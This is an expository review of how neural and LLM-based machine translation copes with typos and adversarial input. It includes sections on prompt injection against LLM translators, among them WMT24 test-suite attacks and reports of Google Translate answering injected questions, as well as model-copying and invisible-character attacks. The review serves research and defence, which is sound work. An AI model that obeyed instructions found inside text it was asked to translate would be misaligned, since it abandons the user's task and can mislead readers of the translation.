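Tan, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Doubly-Trained Adversarial Data Augmentation for Neural Machine Translation*, tried to preserve the meaning by using a second model that translates in the opposite direction. For Chinese-to-English translation, the second model translates from English into Chinese, and the two models share their embeddings for Chinese words. Let L₁ be the loss of the first model and L₂ the loss of the second. The method changes only the shared embeddings, so as to lower

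$$L = -\lambda L_1 + (1-\lambda) L_2$$

with λ = 0.8. This makes the embeddings bad for translating out of Chinese but keeps them useful for translating into it. After 20 rounds, the first model's BLEU score had fallen from 22.8 to 0.3, while the second model's had only fallen from 36.0 to 33.5.

Tan and colleagues then used the changed embeddings to edit training sentences. Each token had a 30% chance of being edited. In four-fifths of the edits, they replaced the token with the one whose original embedding was closest to the token's new embedding. In the rest, they deleted the token. Finally, they gave the undamaged first model some extra training on the edited sentences.

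They compared this with a simpler method that replaces a token with its nearest neighbour in the original embeddings, without any attack. The table shows what share of its clean BLEU score each model lost when 30% of the tokens in the test sentences were replaced by similar ones.

| Extra training | Chinese to English | German to English | French to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 44% | 50% |
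| Clean sentences | 21% | 44% | 49% |
| Simple replacement | 15% | 40% | 46% |
| Attack with two models | 12% | 37% | 45% |

Simple replacement achieved more than half of the improvement in every language pair, and 10 of the 13 percentage points in Chinese. The full method was only 1 to 3 points better. When the test sentences had missing tokens instead, no method helped much. With 30% of the tokens deleted, the Chinese model lost 63% of its score without extra training and 56% after the full method.

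Tan and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Takase and Kiyono, in which simple replacement matched or beat white-box methods on some synthetic noise. Cheng and colleagues' results are more favourable to gradients. Their method gained 2.4 points on the clean validation set, compared with 0.9 for randomly replacing words in both the source and the translation, and 0.4 for randomly blanking out source words. Adding 1.2 million English sentences that a model had translated into Chinese gained 1.8 points. Combining these sentences with adversarial training gained 3.2, so a developer with spare text can use both.

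Random errors can also work well when they imitate a known problem. In *Improving the Robustness of Speech Translation*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2018) tried to make a translation model cope with speech recognition errors. Recognition software may confuse the Chinese words for "affection" and "application", which sound alike, turning a gift full of affection into one that "contains an application". Wrong characters made up about two thirds of their own recogniser's errors, so they replaced random characters in the training data, in one version with others that sound the same. They also gave the model each character's pronunciation as an extra input.

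This raised the BLEU score on noisy text by an average of 3.12 points and slightly improved the score on clean text, without any search for worst cases. But the noisy test sentences were also artificial, and their only errors were characters replaced by others that sound the same, so real speech would be a harder test.

*Subword regularisation*, another method that takes little extra compute, splits words into tokens at random during training. Normally a word is always split the same way, but with this method "translation" might be "trans" and "lation" on one pass and "transl", "at" and "ion" on the next. The model learns to recognise a word from many different fragments, which should help when a typo makes the tokenizer split it in an unusual place.

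*Subword Regularization* (2018) points out that splitting text into tokens is reversible. Varying the split leaves the text unchanged, so it cannot make a training pair wrong, and developers can safely apply it to both the source and the translation. The paper's method uses a small language model to pick plausible splits. *BPE-Dropout* (2019) presents a simpler version for BPE, a common tokenizer that builds tokens by repeatedly merging neighbouring pieces. It skips some merges at random to produce a different split each time. The paper reports better translations than with ordinary BPE on many tasks, and more robustness to noisy input.

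*Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) also found that subword regularisation makes models more robust. On two of its test sets, models with BPE-dropout kept 84% and 90% of their BLEU scores after the researchers added misspellings. These models and tests differ from those in the studies of adversarial training, so the scores don't show which approach is better. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* notes that regularisation usually takes less computation than adversarial training but can be weaker against targeted attacks. A developer who mainly worries about ordinary typos has good reason to try subword regularisation first.

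### Does robustness carry over to other languages?

Covering every kind of noise in every language would require a lot of training data. A multilingual model might need less if training on noisy French also helped it with noisy German. Pan, Supryadi and Xiong (2023) tested this in *Is Robustness Transferable across Languages in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation?* by adding noise to only one language pair in the training data. Their edits were random, so the results concern robustness to noise in general, not to worst cases.

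In the first experiment, the model translated from English into four languages, and only the English-to-French training data contained misspellings. The BLEU score on misspelled English rose from 28.0 to 38.8 for French, and from 16.6 to 22.2 for German. The improvement in German is not very surprising, since the source language was English in both cases.

The second experiment was harder because the source languages differed. The model translated into English, and only the French source sentences had misspellings in training. The score rose by 13.7 points on misspelled French, and by 2.4 points for German, 3.5 for Spanish and 3.3 for Italian, so some of the robustness carried over.

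The benefit seems to depend on a shared encoder. When Pan and colleagues gave each source language its own encoder, the German and Italian scores each fell by 0.3 points and the Spanish score rose by 0.2. With a shared encoder, the internal representations of misspelled sentences in the different languages also moved closer together.

Pan and colleagues conclude that robustness to misspellings carries over better between related languages, and robustness to changed words better between distant ones. The second conclusion is doubtful because they measured the gain relative to the score on noisy text, and character edits hardly affect Chinese. Character edits lowered the Chinese score by only 0.8 points, and training on misspelled French recovered 0.7 points. Word edits lowered it by 5.9 points, and training on French with changed words recovered 2.6. The gain was larger for word edits, but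 it was a smaller share of the points lost.

Robustness can carry over from text to speech. *Cross-Modal Robustness Transfer (CMRT)* (2026) describes training a speech translation system on adversarial text, without any adversarial speech. The system included NLLB, a large multilingual translation model, yet it lost 5.2 BLEU points on average under Morpheus, an attack that changes the grammatical forms of words. Training with adversarial text raised the score under attack by 4.4 points on average and barely lowered the score on clean speech. This kind of adversarial training was therefore still useful despite large-scale training on ordinary text.

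### Applying the idea to LLMs

Unlike NLLB, an encoder-decoder model, an LLM that translates can read other material along with the source sentence, such as passages retrieved by a search program. A wrong passage may mislead the model. *Exposing the Cracks* (2025) describes training LLM translators to resist this problem. The researchers took existing training sets of 507 to 1,456 sentence pairs, added retrieved text with the opposite meaning, and kept the correct translations. They then fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which needs far less computing power than updating the whole model because it trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

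A model trained only on misleading passages could learn to ignore every passage, including useful ones. One version of the training therefore adds examples with no passage and examples with correct passages, which the model has to tell apart from the misleading ones. This is the coverage problem again, since the training data has to represent good context as well as bad. Unlike the perturbations above, this one affects the added context and not the source sentence. The misleading passages give the opposite of the right meaning, and nobody searched for the wording that would hurt a particular model most.

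One LLM can also write the attacks used to train another. For instance, *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) prompts GPT-5.2 to write five versions of a training example that keep the meaning and expected answer but increase the other model's loss. One version misspells "year was" as "yea waIs" in a question about when a grotto at Notre Dame was built, and the correct answer is still 1896.

That example uses question answering, but the same prompt could ask for difficult versions of a sentence to translate. It should produce fewer wrong pairs than replacing words by gradient, since an LLM can judge whether a sentence still means the same thing. However, the prompt contains no information about which errors are difficult for the model being trained, so GPT-5.2 can only guess. To get closer to the model's actual worst cases, a developer would have to run that model on each version and keep those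 with the highest loss.

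## How fragile are the large models that translate today?

Large models tolerate typos much better than earlier, smaller translation models, though they still lose quality when a text contains many errors. LLMs may also follow an instruction in the source text instead of translating it.

### How quickly does quality fall?

Ben Peters and André Martins compared small and large models in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*. They took sentences from FLORES-200, a standard translation test, and put typing errors into 10% to 100% of the words. Each test used one kind of error: swapped letters, deleted letters, doubled letters or keyboard typos.

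The smallest systems were the OPUS models, encoder-decoder models that each translate one language pair and have 74 million to 235 million parameters. NLLB has the same basic design but covers 202 languages, and the version tested has 3.3 billion parameters. The other two were LLMs: TowerInstruct, with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-3.5, whose size is unknown.

On clean text these systems were close. From English into French, OPUS scored 87.74 on COMET and GPT-3.5 scored 88.83. To describe how quickly each one got worse, Peters and Martins fitted a straight line to its losses. Let p be the share of words with an error and d(p) the change in COMET from the clean score. The line and its slope s are

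$$d(p) \approx s\,p, \qquad s = \frac{\sum_k p_k\, d(p_k)}{\sum_k p_k^2}$$

where the sums run over the noise levels tested. They call s the COMET-slope. It estimates how many points a model would lose if every word contained an error, so a slope near zero means that the model is robust.

For swapped letters in English-to-French translation, the slope was −71.02 for OPUS and −4.46 for GPT-3.5. By this estimate, errors in 10% of the words cost OPUS about 7.1 points and GPT-3.5 about 0.4. The slopes for all four kinds of error in the same direction were:

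| Model | Swap | Deletion | Doubling | Keyboard typo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | −71.02 | −64.33 | −47.42 | −73.35 |
| NLLB | −21.81 | −21.56 | −3.60 | −25.07 |
| TowerInstruct | −18.70 | −18.64 | −2.88 | −27.13 |
| GPT-3.5 | −4.46 | −7.32 | −1.32 | −8.17 |

A straight line is a simplification. For OPUS, it implies a COMET score of about 17 when every word has a swap, but even output that shares almost nothing with the reference can score well above that. The real curve therefore probably drops steeply at first and then levels out, in which case a few typos would lower OPUS's score by more than 7 points.

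GPT-3.5 handled swaps much worse when translating from Korean into English. Its slope there was −20.89, close to NLLB's −22.89, compared with between −3.8 and −6.8 in the other seven translation directions.

Peters and Martins also measured how fluent the output was. As they swapped more letters in French sentences, the English translations from NLLB and GPT-3.5 became less accurate but stayed fluent.

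### Why are the newer models sturdier?

Neither size nor training on many languages is enough to make a model robust. NLLB, the smallest of the open large models, is about 14 times the size of the largest OPUS models, and only the OPUS models handle a single language pair, so either difference could explain why OPUS is less robust. To check, Peters and Martins ran the swap test on two more multilingual models of nearly equal size. The 1.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB did about as well as the larger version, but M2M, with 1.2 billion parameters, did almost as badly as OPUS.

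Size may still help, because a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB did worse than the larger ones. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size either, because NLLB's developers trained the small version to imitate a 54-billion-parameter model.

None of the open models was trained with a method designed for robustness, such as adversarial training. Their training data may simply have contained more misspelled text, but Peters and Martins didn't test this and leave the cause open.

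In clean English, the OPUS tokenizer produced 1.25 tokens per word, and a keyboard typo in every word raised this to 2.71. The same change raised the number from 1.40 to 2.20 for NLLB and from 1.24 to 2.23 for GPT-3.5. Typos therefore split words into more tokens for OPUS than for the other two. But the tokenizers can't explain why NLLB lost about three times as much quality as GPT-3.5 when translating into French, because the two ended up with almost the same number of tokens per word.

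The Korean results also cast doubt on the idea that token overlap determines robustness. The TowerInstruct tokenizer already splits clean Korean into 6.37 tokens per word, which is close to splitting it into single bytes, so one error changes only a few tokens. After a swap in every word, the overlap between the clean and misspelled token sequences was 50.0 out of 100 for TowerInstruct and 27.6 for NLLB. Yet TowerInstruct's slope from Korean into English was slightly worse, at −26.16 compared with −22.89 for NLLB.

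### Posts from social media

Peters and Martins also tested the models on real posts, since artificial typos in every word are a stress test. On Reddit comments from the MTNT dataset, translated from English into French, GPT-3.5 scored 81.33 on COMET, TowerInstruct 80.65, NLLB 79.20 and OPUS 77.51. The models ranked in the same order for most of the artificial errors. But the comments contain few misspellings, so the ranking could reflect better knowledge of slang rather than robustness to typos.

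MultiLexNorm, a collection made up mostly of tweets, allows a better test because people have written a cleaned version of every post. It has no reference translations, so Peters and Martins used CometKiwi. Let x_c be the cleaned post, y_c its translation, and y_n the translation of the original, noisy post. The loss of quality is

$$\Delta QE = QE(x_c, y_c) - QE(x_c, y_n)$$

Both translations are scored against the same cleaned source, so the difference in scores comes from the noise's effect on the output. Between 7% and 9% of the words in these posts were noisy.

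| Direction | OPUS | NLLB | TowerInstruct | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 6.54 | 2.73 | 1.74 | 1.15 |
| German to English | 4.04 | 2.70 | 2.18 | 1.32 |
| English to Spanish | 4.51 | 2.16 | 1.50 | 0.72 |
| Spanish to English | 2.80 | 2.39 | 1.98 | 0.91 |

The large models also held up better on real noise, though by a smaller margin. From English into German, OPUS lost about six times as much quality as GPT-3.5 on tweets. As more letters were swapped, its quality fell 19 times as fast as GPT-3.5's. The two ratios come from different metrics, so they are only roughly comparable.

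### When does correcting the spelling help?

If a model can't handle typos, a developer can correct the source text before translating it. Peters and Martins tried two correctors for English. One was JamSpell, a fast spell-checker that processes only three words at a time. The other was mT5-Large, a neural network with 1.2 billion parameters, which they trained to restore misspelled sentences.

Both correctors, JamSpell and mT5, repaired much of the damage. When every word contained a swap, the misspelled text had a chrF similarity of 40.0 to the original. JamSpell raised this to 75.5 and mT5 to 85.8.

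Whether correction improved the translation depended on the model. When at least half of the words contained errors, correction with mT5 raised OPUS's score by more than 40 COMET points. NLLB and TowerInstruct gained less, and GPT-3.5 got slightly worse. Correcting text that has no errors does little harm, since mT5 never lowered the score by more than 0.11 points and JamSpell never by more than half a point.

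On Reddit comments, however, both correctors lowered the scores of all four systems, even OPUS, by at least a point. The correctors had been trained on other kinds of text, and the comments contained few real misspellings, so the mistakes they introduced outweighed the ones they fixed. With TowerInstruct as the translator, mT5 improved 29.2% of the translations and made 34.5% worse, while JamSpell improved 9.4% and made 23.8% worse.

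Choosing the best of the uncorrected and corrected versions for each sentence would have raised OPUS's score from 77.51 to 78.65, but that choice requires a reference translation. Some extra training on Reddit comments raised the score to 79.37 without any correction. Correcting the source therefore makes most sense for a weak model and text full of ordinary typos.

### Newer open models and more languages

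GPT-3.5 and TowerInstruct are now old. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 newer open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. It covered five tasks, including translation, and 12 languages, including Armenian, Bengali, Georgian and Tamil.

The program MulTypo imitates how people mistype on the keyboard of each language. For example, it replaces a letter only with one from a neighbouring key, and swaps two letters only if a typist would use different hands for them. It also puts more errors into long words and towards the ends of words, and leaves numbers alone. Native speakers found the errors natural in an average of 10.0 of 15 altered English sentences, compared with 4.8 of 15 for a simpler program that ignored the keyboard. In Arabic, MulTypo did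 no better than the simpler program.

Even small amounts of noise lowered the scores. With a typo rate of 10%, the average score over all tasks and languages fell by 9.9% for the smallest Gemma model and by 3.7% for the largest. The Qwen models lost 5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7%, from smallest to largest, so larger models weren't always more robust. Training models to follow instructions raised their scores on clean text but didn't make them more robust, nor did adding more worked examples to the prompt.

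For translation alone, Zhao and colleagues report how one Gemma model with 4 billion parameters responded to different kinds of error. These are its average scores over English, German, French and Hindi:

| Kind of error | 10% typo rate | 40% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MulTypo | 35.35 | 31.39 | 29.68 |
| Random letters, ignoring the keyboard | 35.47 | 30.16 | 24.21 |
| Real edits from Wikipedia | 35.20 | 28.12 | 22.47 |

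Zhao and colleagues conclude that models cope relatively well with realistic errors, perhaps because similar ones occur in their training data. The translation scores support this for MulTypo but not for the Wikipedia errors, which lowered the scores most. One likely reason is that some Wikipedia edits replace a word with one that has a different meaning, which also changes the correct translation.

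The source language mattered too. Gemma models were more robust when translating from English than into English. TowerInstruct showed the same pattern when letters were swapped, with slopes between −17 and −19 from English and between −26 and −29 into English. Averaged over all tasks, a 10% typo rate lowered Gemma's scores by 1.5% in German, 2.8% in French, 10.6% in Bengali and 11.9% in Russian. Russian has plenty of training data, so a shortage of data can't fully explain these differences. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a familiar script also helps.

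### When the source text contains an instruction

A translator who receives an exam paper that begins "Answer the following questions" should translate the sentence and leave the questions unanswered. An LLM may answer them because it receives its instructions and the source text in a single stream. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection. This isn't a failure to understand the source, since the text can be correctly spelled and easy to read.

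Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, studied whether larger models are easier or harder to divert in this way. They translated the 817 English questions of TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, into German, French, Romanian and Russian using mBART-50, which they chose because it had been trained only to translate and has no tendency to answer questions. They then removed the bad translations. For the attack, they put an instruction before each question to answer it and not translate it.

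BLEU turned out to be a poor way to detect a successful attack. For a question about which films Australia still bans as offensive, a good translation scored 23, while an answer saying that Australia bans no films for that reason scored 39 because it shared more words with the reference. Sun and Miceli-Barone therefore counted how many outputs ended with a question mark, since a translated question should have one and an answer normally doesn't.

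The measure is simple but crude. Without an example translation in the prompt, Llama 2 often repeated an English question instead of translating it, and this counted as a success because of the question mark. The T5 models sometimes produced only blank spaces, which counted as a failure even though they hadn't followed the attacker's instruction.

Larger models did worse in some cases. GPT-3 and InstructGPT, an early version trained to follow instructions, came in four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The middle sizes resisted the attack best when translating from English into German and French, and the largest did much worse. Two later OpenAI models, which Sun and Miceli-Barone treat as equally large, did not have this problem, so size alone did not cause it.

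Llama 2 also got worse with size when its prompt contained no example, but adding a single example translation stopped the decline. The chat version of Llama 2 did worst at the middle size, and the T5 models showed no clear trend, so larger models aren't always more vulnerable. Where larger models did worse, one possible reason is that very small models can't answer questions well, so an instruction to answer has less effect on them.

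Sun and Miceli-Barone also found that models were more likely to answer a question if it was in English. These are the shares of outputs that ended in a question mark, averaged over the models:

| Direction | Clean question | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|
| German to English | 90.4% | 62.9% |
| English to German | 73.1% | 48.6% |
| French to English | 92.6% | 73.4% |
| English to French | 73.9% | 54.5% |

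The scores from English are lower in both columns, but the attack lowered scores by about the same amount in each direction: 27.5 and 24.5 points between German and English, and 19.2 and 19.4 between French and English. So the models answered English questions instead of translating them more often even without an attack, and the added instruction was no more effective in English. The averages also cover different models, because the T5 models translated only from English.

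### The 2024 competition systems

Later that year, Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024), in *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, ran a larger set of attacks on the systems in the WMT24 competition. They tested clean questions and five attacks. One was a direct instruction to answer. Another imitated a finished translation and then set a new task, so that the system might apply its own instructions only to the first part. A third version added an example of a question with its answer. The last two put the same material into JSON, a format for exchanging data, which might confuse a system that also uses JSON internally.

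They divided the systems into general LLMs, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, LLMs with further training on translation, commercial online services, and other systems, which were mostly encoder-decoder models. A version of GPT-4 judged whether each output was a translation, an answer or something else. For the direct instruction, the results were:

| Systems | Question mark, clean | Question mark, attacked | Judged a translation | Judged an answer |
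|---|---|---|---|---|
| General LLMs | 98% | 62% | 48% | 46% |
| LLMs trained for translation | 98% | 95% | 65% | 26% |
| Online services | 100% | 94% | 76% | 14% |
| Other systems | 78% | 72% | 40% | 22% |

The general LLMs were the easiest to divert. They failed even though the organisers included four example translations in their prompts, so the remedy that worked for Llama 2 doesn't work reliably for other models.

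It is less certain how robust the translation-trained LLMs were. The judge classified 26% of their outputs as answers, but 95% of the outputs ended in a question mark, which plain answers rarely do, so it may have mistaken some translations for answers. For every type of system, it also classified about 6% of the outputs for clean questions as answers. The other systems scored low partly because they translated poorly. The judge classified only 62% of their outputs for clean questions as translations.

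The online services lost most of their advantage when the attack imitated a finished translation. The judge then classified 32% of their outputs as answers, compared with 39% for general LLMs and 31% for LLMs trained for translation. The fact that a system resists one kind of injection is therefore weak evidence that it will resist another.

The systems gave fewer answers when the attack was in JSON. Averaged over all systems, the share of outputs judged to be translations rose from 41% for the imitated translation to 62% for the same attack in JSON, while the share that were neither translations nor answers barely changed, from 26% to 27%. The judge's labels therefore don't support Miceli-Barone and Sun's suggestion that the format confused the systems into producing irrelevant text.

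Systems that translated clean text better also tended to resist attacks slightly better. Attacks succeeded about 1.6 percentage points less often, on average, against a system that scored 10 BLEU points higher. Translation quality explained only 14% of the variation in attack success between systems, so it is a poor guide to which ones resist injection.

The competition also provided more evidence about the effect of English. Miceli-Barone and Sun attacked systems that translate from Czech into Ukrainian and from Japanese into Chinese, writing the attacks once in the source language and once in English. Against general LLMs, the direct instruction worked less well in English, and the share of outputs that the judge counted as translations was 38 percentage points higher. The online services did worse with some of the English attacks, often because they wrote in the wrong language. Whether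 English makes an attack more effective therefore depends on the system and the attack.

### Google Translate in February 2026

In *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*, Yao (2025) announced on 12 December 2025 that Google Translate would use Gemini, Google's family of LLMs. About two months later, people discovered that an instruction in the source text could sometimes make Google Translate answer a question. According to The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words*, a Tumblr user found the method first, and others showed that it was not limited to harmless questions.

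The most detailed account is an informal test from 7 February 2026, posted online as *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model behaviors behind task-specific fine-tuning*. Google Translate answered one of the questions in about half of the attempts. The method worked on translations from several languages into English but not from English into other languages, and rewording the instruction usually made it fail. Some readers couldn't reproduce the result, and others got it on a desktop computer but not on a phone. Google may have been serving different models to different users, so nobody can work out the attack's overall success rate from these reports.

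Android Authority reported on 9 February that the problem affected only the newer Advanced mode and that Google had not commented. Android Central's *Google Translate’s latest upgrade surprised everyone by turning into a chatbot* recommended the older Classic mode to anyone who needed predictable translations.

Google has commented on such attacks in other contexts. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* says the company's bug reward programme excludes jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards normally prevent. One reason is that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026), a post about Google's office software rather than Translate, a member of the company's security team writes that companies can't solve injection through outside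 content once and for all.

The point about a user's own session fits the February reports, in which people mostly tricked a translator they were using themselves. It fits less well when someone translates a stranger's message or a foreign website, because the attacker writes the text and the victim reads the translation, often unable to check the original. The informal test didn't cover websites or documents, so it doesn't show whether that attack would have worked on Google Translate.

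### Defences and their cost

The simplest defences change the prompt. A developer can put markers around the source text, repeat the instruction to translate after it, or warn the model not to follow any instructions in the text. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that these methods add little overhead, but that their effect depends on the model, task and attack, and that they give no signal when they fail. An attacker can also imitate the markers, which is the idea behind the JSON attacks at WMT24.

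Further training on translation seems to help more. Under the direct instruction, translation-trained LLMs kept the question mark in 95% of their outputs, compared with 62% for general LLMs. The two groups also used different underlying models and prompts, so this wasn't a controlled experiment. A fairer test would compare one model before and after the extra training.

Another approach is to detect injected instructions and refuse to translate any text that contains one. This is a poor solution for translation because exam papers, recipes and manuals are full of instructions that the reader wants translated. A detector may also reject a text because of an attack that the model would have ignored.

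Qin and colleagues therefore try to predict whether the model will obey. Their method uses attention weights from the stage when the model has read the whole prompt but hasn't started to write. For each attention head, let S_ins be the total weight that the last token of the prompt gives to the developer's instructions, and S_data the weight it gives to the user's text. The head's score is

$$\rho = \frac{S_{\text{ins}}}{S_{\text{ins}} + S_{\text{data}} + \epsilon}$$

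where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.3 to the instructions, 0.5 to the text and 0.2 to formatting tokens, which the score ignores. Then ρ is 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38. If an order in the text draws 0.1 of the weight away from the developer's instructions, ρ falls to 0.25.

Two small classifiers use the scores of all the attention heads. One predicts whether the text contains an injected instruction, and the other predicts whether the model will follow it. The system refuses only if both classifiers predict yes. For this to work, attention has to be a reliable sign of the model's behaviour, but it doesn't have to cause it.

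Qin and colleagues measure overblocking by the share of harmless attacks, meaning those the model would have ignored, that the defence still blocks. If the model would obey 10 of 100 texts with injected instructions, a detector that rejects all 100 stops every successful attack but also blocks all 90 harmless ones. If the second classifier catches nine of the 10 dangerous texts and wrongly rejects five of the other 90, that share falls from 100% to about 6%, and one of the 100 attacks succeeds.

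Those numbers are invented, but Qin and colleagues report a result in the same direction. Across four tasks and six open models, their method kept detection nearly perfect and substantially reduced unnecessary refusals, especially with well-designed prompts. The method needs access to the model's attention weights, so a company could add it to its own translator, but a customer of a closed service could not. It also leaves the texts it correctly rejects untranslated.

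### Why typo tests miss this weakness

Tolerating typos and keeping the text to be translated separate from instructions are different properties. GPT-3.5 handled typos best in nearly all of Peters and Martins' tests, while general LLMs were the easiest to divert with a direct instruction at WMT24. An OPUS model handles typos badly, but it should rarely answer a question instead of translating it, because it has learned only to translate. These results come from different tests and mostly different models, so they don't show that improving one property weakens the other.

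A remedy for typos may do nothing against injected instructions, and vice versa. A spell-checker leaves a correctly spelled instruction unchanged. A model that reads misspelled words easily can presumably also follow a misspelled instruction, which a filter that searches for suspicious phrases might miss. Researchers could measure how often this happens by running the typo and injection tests on the same models, then combining them by misspelling the injected instructions.

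## Does publishing attacks help or harm users of translation?

Publishing an attack informs developers and attackers at the same time. It probably helps users when developers hear about the weakness first and can fix it without much effort or loss of translation quality. Developers can fix some weaknesses this way, but the known defences against other attacks are only partial and make translations worse for everyone.

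### The case for each view

Boucher (2024), in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, argues that the benefits of publishing attacks far outweigh the harm. Developers need to understand an attack to defend against it, and in his experience they prioritize fixing a weakness when they know researchers will publish it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Putting words into the system's mouth*, add that a weakness still exists if nobody writes about it, and that people who use translation for something important should know the risk. They also expect scrutiny by many people to make translation systems more reliable, as it is supposed to do for open-source software.

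Points made in the same papers can also support withholding attacks. Wang and colleagues call their attack straightforward and say it takes little knowledge, so the weakness is urgent to fix but the attack is easy to copy. Boucher imagines a government that wants to incite violence against a minority in a language that a social media company's moderators can't read. The government could invisibly alter its posts to disrupt both the translations that the moderators rely on and the software that flags abuse. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, accept that their work could help attackers in the short term. Attackers could keep that advantage for years if no good defence exists.

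Others might object that contrived attacks matter little and divert effort from ordinary errors. Wallace and colleagues say they designed their attacks to be "somewhat ludicrous" to avoid exposing real-world failures. That limits the harm, but also what developers can learn about the failures users encounter. Ordinary text also causes plenty of errors, as He and colleagues found with Google Translate and Guerreiro and colleagues found with large multilingual models.

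Much of this disagreement is about facts: whether attacks work on real services, how much damage they could do, and whether developers respond to them.

### Copying a commercial translator

The strongest attacks use a model's gradients, which companies keep secret. Wallace and colleagues got around this by building copies of the companies' models. They sent about 4.5 million English sentences to Google, Bing and the translation company Systran, and trained their own models on the German translations they received. They estimate that collecting this data could cost as little as $10. The table compares the BLEU scores of the services and the copies.

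| Test text | Model | Google | Bing | Systran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Service | 32.0 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| News | Copy | 31.5 | 32.4 | 27.6 |
| TED talks | Service | 32.0 | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| TED talks | Copy | 31.1 | 32.0 | 31.4 |

A copy can score about as well as the original while making different mistakes, so Wallace and colleagues also compared the services' translations with the copies' and got BLEU scores between 65.6 and 69.0. In a separate experiment, two models with the same design and training data but different random starting values scored 62.1 against each other. The comparison is rough because that experiment used another test set and translated from German into English, but the copies do seem to reproduce some of the services' quirks.

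The researchers then attacked the copies and sent the resulting sentences to the real services. One attack tried to replace a German word with its opposite. The last column of the table is the product of the first two and gives the share of all 200 test sentences on which the attack fooled the service.

| Service | Success on the copy | Share of these that also worked on the service | Overall success on the service |
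|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 87.5% | 22.0% | 19% |
| Bing | 79.5% | 12.0% | 10% |
| Systran | 77.0% | 23.0% | 18% |

Some of these successes may not be real errors, because the edits may have changed the source's meaning. When Wu and colleagues later tested a version of this attack, Targeted Flips, on another model, about two thirds of its successes came from such edits. Wallace and colleagues stopped the attack from writing the opposite word into the English, but that wouldn't rule out every change of meaning.

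At least one of their examples is a clear error, though not an absurd one. The researchers changed 100°F to 102°F in a plea for help from someone in dangerous heat, and Google's German translation gave the temperature as 22°C, which is mild. Anyone could write that sentence, so the example weakens the objection that attacks only concern strange text. But the researchers picked their examples by hand, and one example can't show how common such errors are.

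Other attacks were much less natural. One turned a threat into English gibberish that still produced the threat in German. Google translated one such input as an announcement that a country was being bombed. Between 11% and 17.5% of these attacks on the copies also worked on the services. Another attack added a fixed phrase to the end of any sentence, which made Systran's translations almost unrelated to the originals. The BLEU score between the new and original translations was 5.46, compared with about 60 when the researchers added random tokens. A different phrase made Bing leave out everything that followed it in 76 of 100 texts. An attacker could use this to hide the end of a message from someone who reads only the translation.

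Copying made the attacks more effective, but some worked without it. Attacks built on a model trained only on public data worked on Google 8.8% of the time, about half as often as attacks built on the copy. This fits Merkhofer and colleagues' finding that attacks seldom transfer between unrelated models but succeed on some individual sentences.

Wallace and colleagues also designed a defence against attackers who train a copy of a translation service on its output. For each sentence, the service generates 100 alternative translations and sometimes returns one that is nearly as good as the original but would mislead the copy. They tested this only on their own models. In one case, it lowered the copy's score from 34.5 to 32.7 BLEU and the defended model's from 34.6 to 33.8. At the strictest setting, the share of gibberish attacks that transferred from the copy to the defended model fell from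 38% to 27%. It probably can't fall to zero, because 11.5% transferred even between two models trained on separate halves of the data. The defence would therefore give every user slightly worse translations and require much more computation, while stopping fewer than a third of the attacks that would otherwise transfer.

### Text that looks unchanged

*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) studies changes to text that, unlike misspellings, readers can't see. Computers store each character as a number, and a translation model processes those numbers, not the shapes on the screen. Two characters with different numbers can look the same, and some characters are invisible or change the order in which the text appears.

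In an example from Boucher, the reader sees an English instruction to send money to account 1234, but the digits are stored in reverse, so the French translation says to send it to account 4321. These changes fit the definition of an adversarial example better than most misspellings do, because the reader sees exactly the original text and has no doubt about what it means.

Boucher and colleagues tested 500 sentences on an English-to-French model published by Facebook. They also tested models for other language tasks and found that a single hidden change could seriously reduce quality and three could make most of the models useless. They then attacked Google Translate and Microsoft's translation service, using only 20 short sentences because the services charge for use. The attacks worked on both, and sentences altered to attack one service also damaged the other's translations. These results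 show that commercial systems were vulnerable in 2021, but the sample is too small to estimate how often an attack would succeed.

According to Boucher, the developers of a spam filter discussed invisible characters in 2018 after finding them in sextortion scams, so keeping the research secret would not have kept the basic idea from criminals. However, Boucher and colleagues also released all the altered sentences from their experiments and a program that generates the attacks, which saves an attacker some work.

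This weakness is also easier to fix than it is to stop people copying models. One defence displays the text as an image, reads it back with character-recognition software and translates the result. It stopped every attack that used invisible, reordered or deleted characters, and most that used look-alike characters. But the software sometimes misread normal text, which lowered the BLEU score on clean sentences by 6.2%.

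Another defence, which takes fewer resources, removes invisible characters before translation and puts reordered text back into the order that the reader sees. But the rules have to allow for differences between languages. Persian, for example, normally spells many words with an invisible character, so a filter designed for English could damage ordinary Persian text.

### Tampering with the training data

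All of these attacks change the text that a user submits, whereas data poisoning changes the model itself by planting misleading examples in its training data. The model then mistranslates ordinary, unaltered sentences, in which neither the writer nor a filter can find anything wrong.

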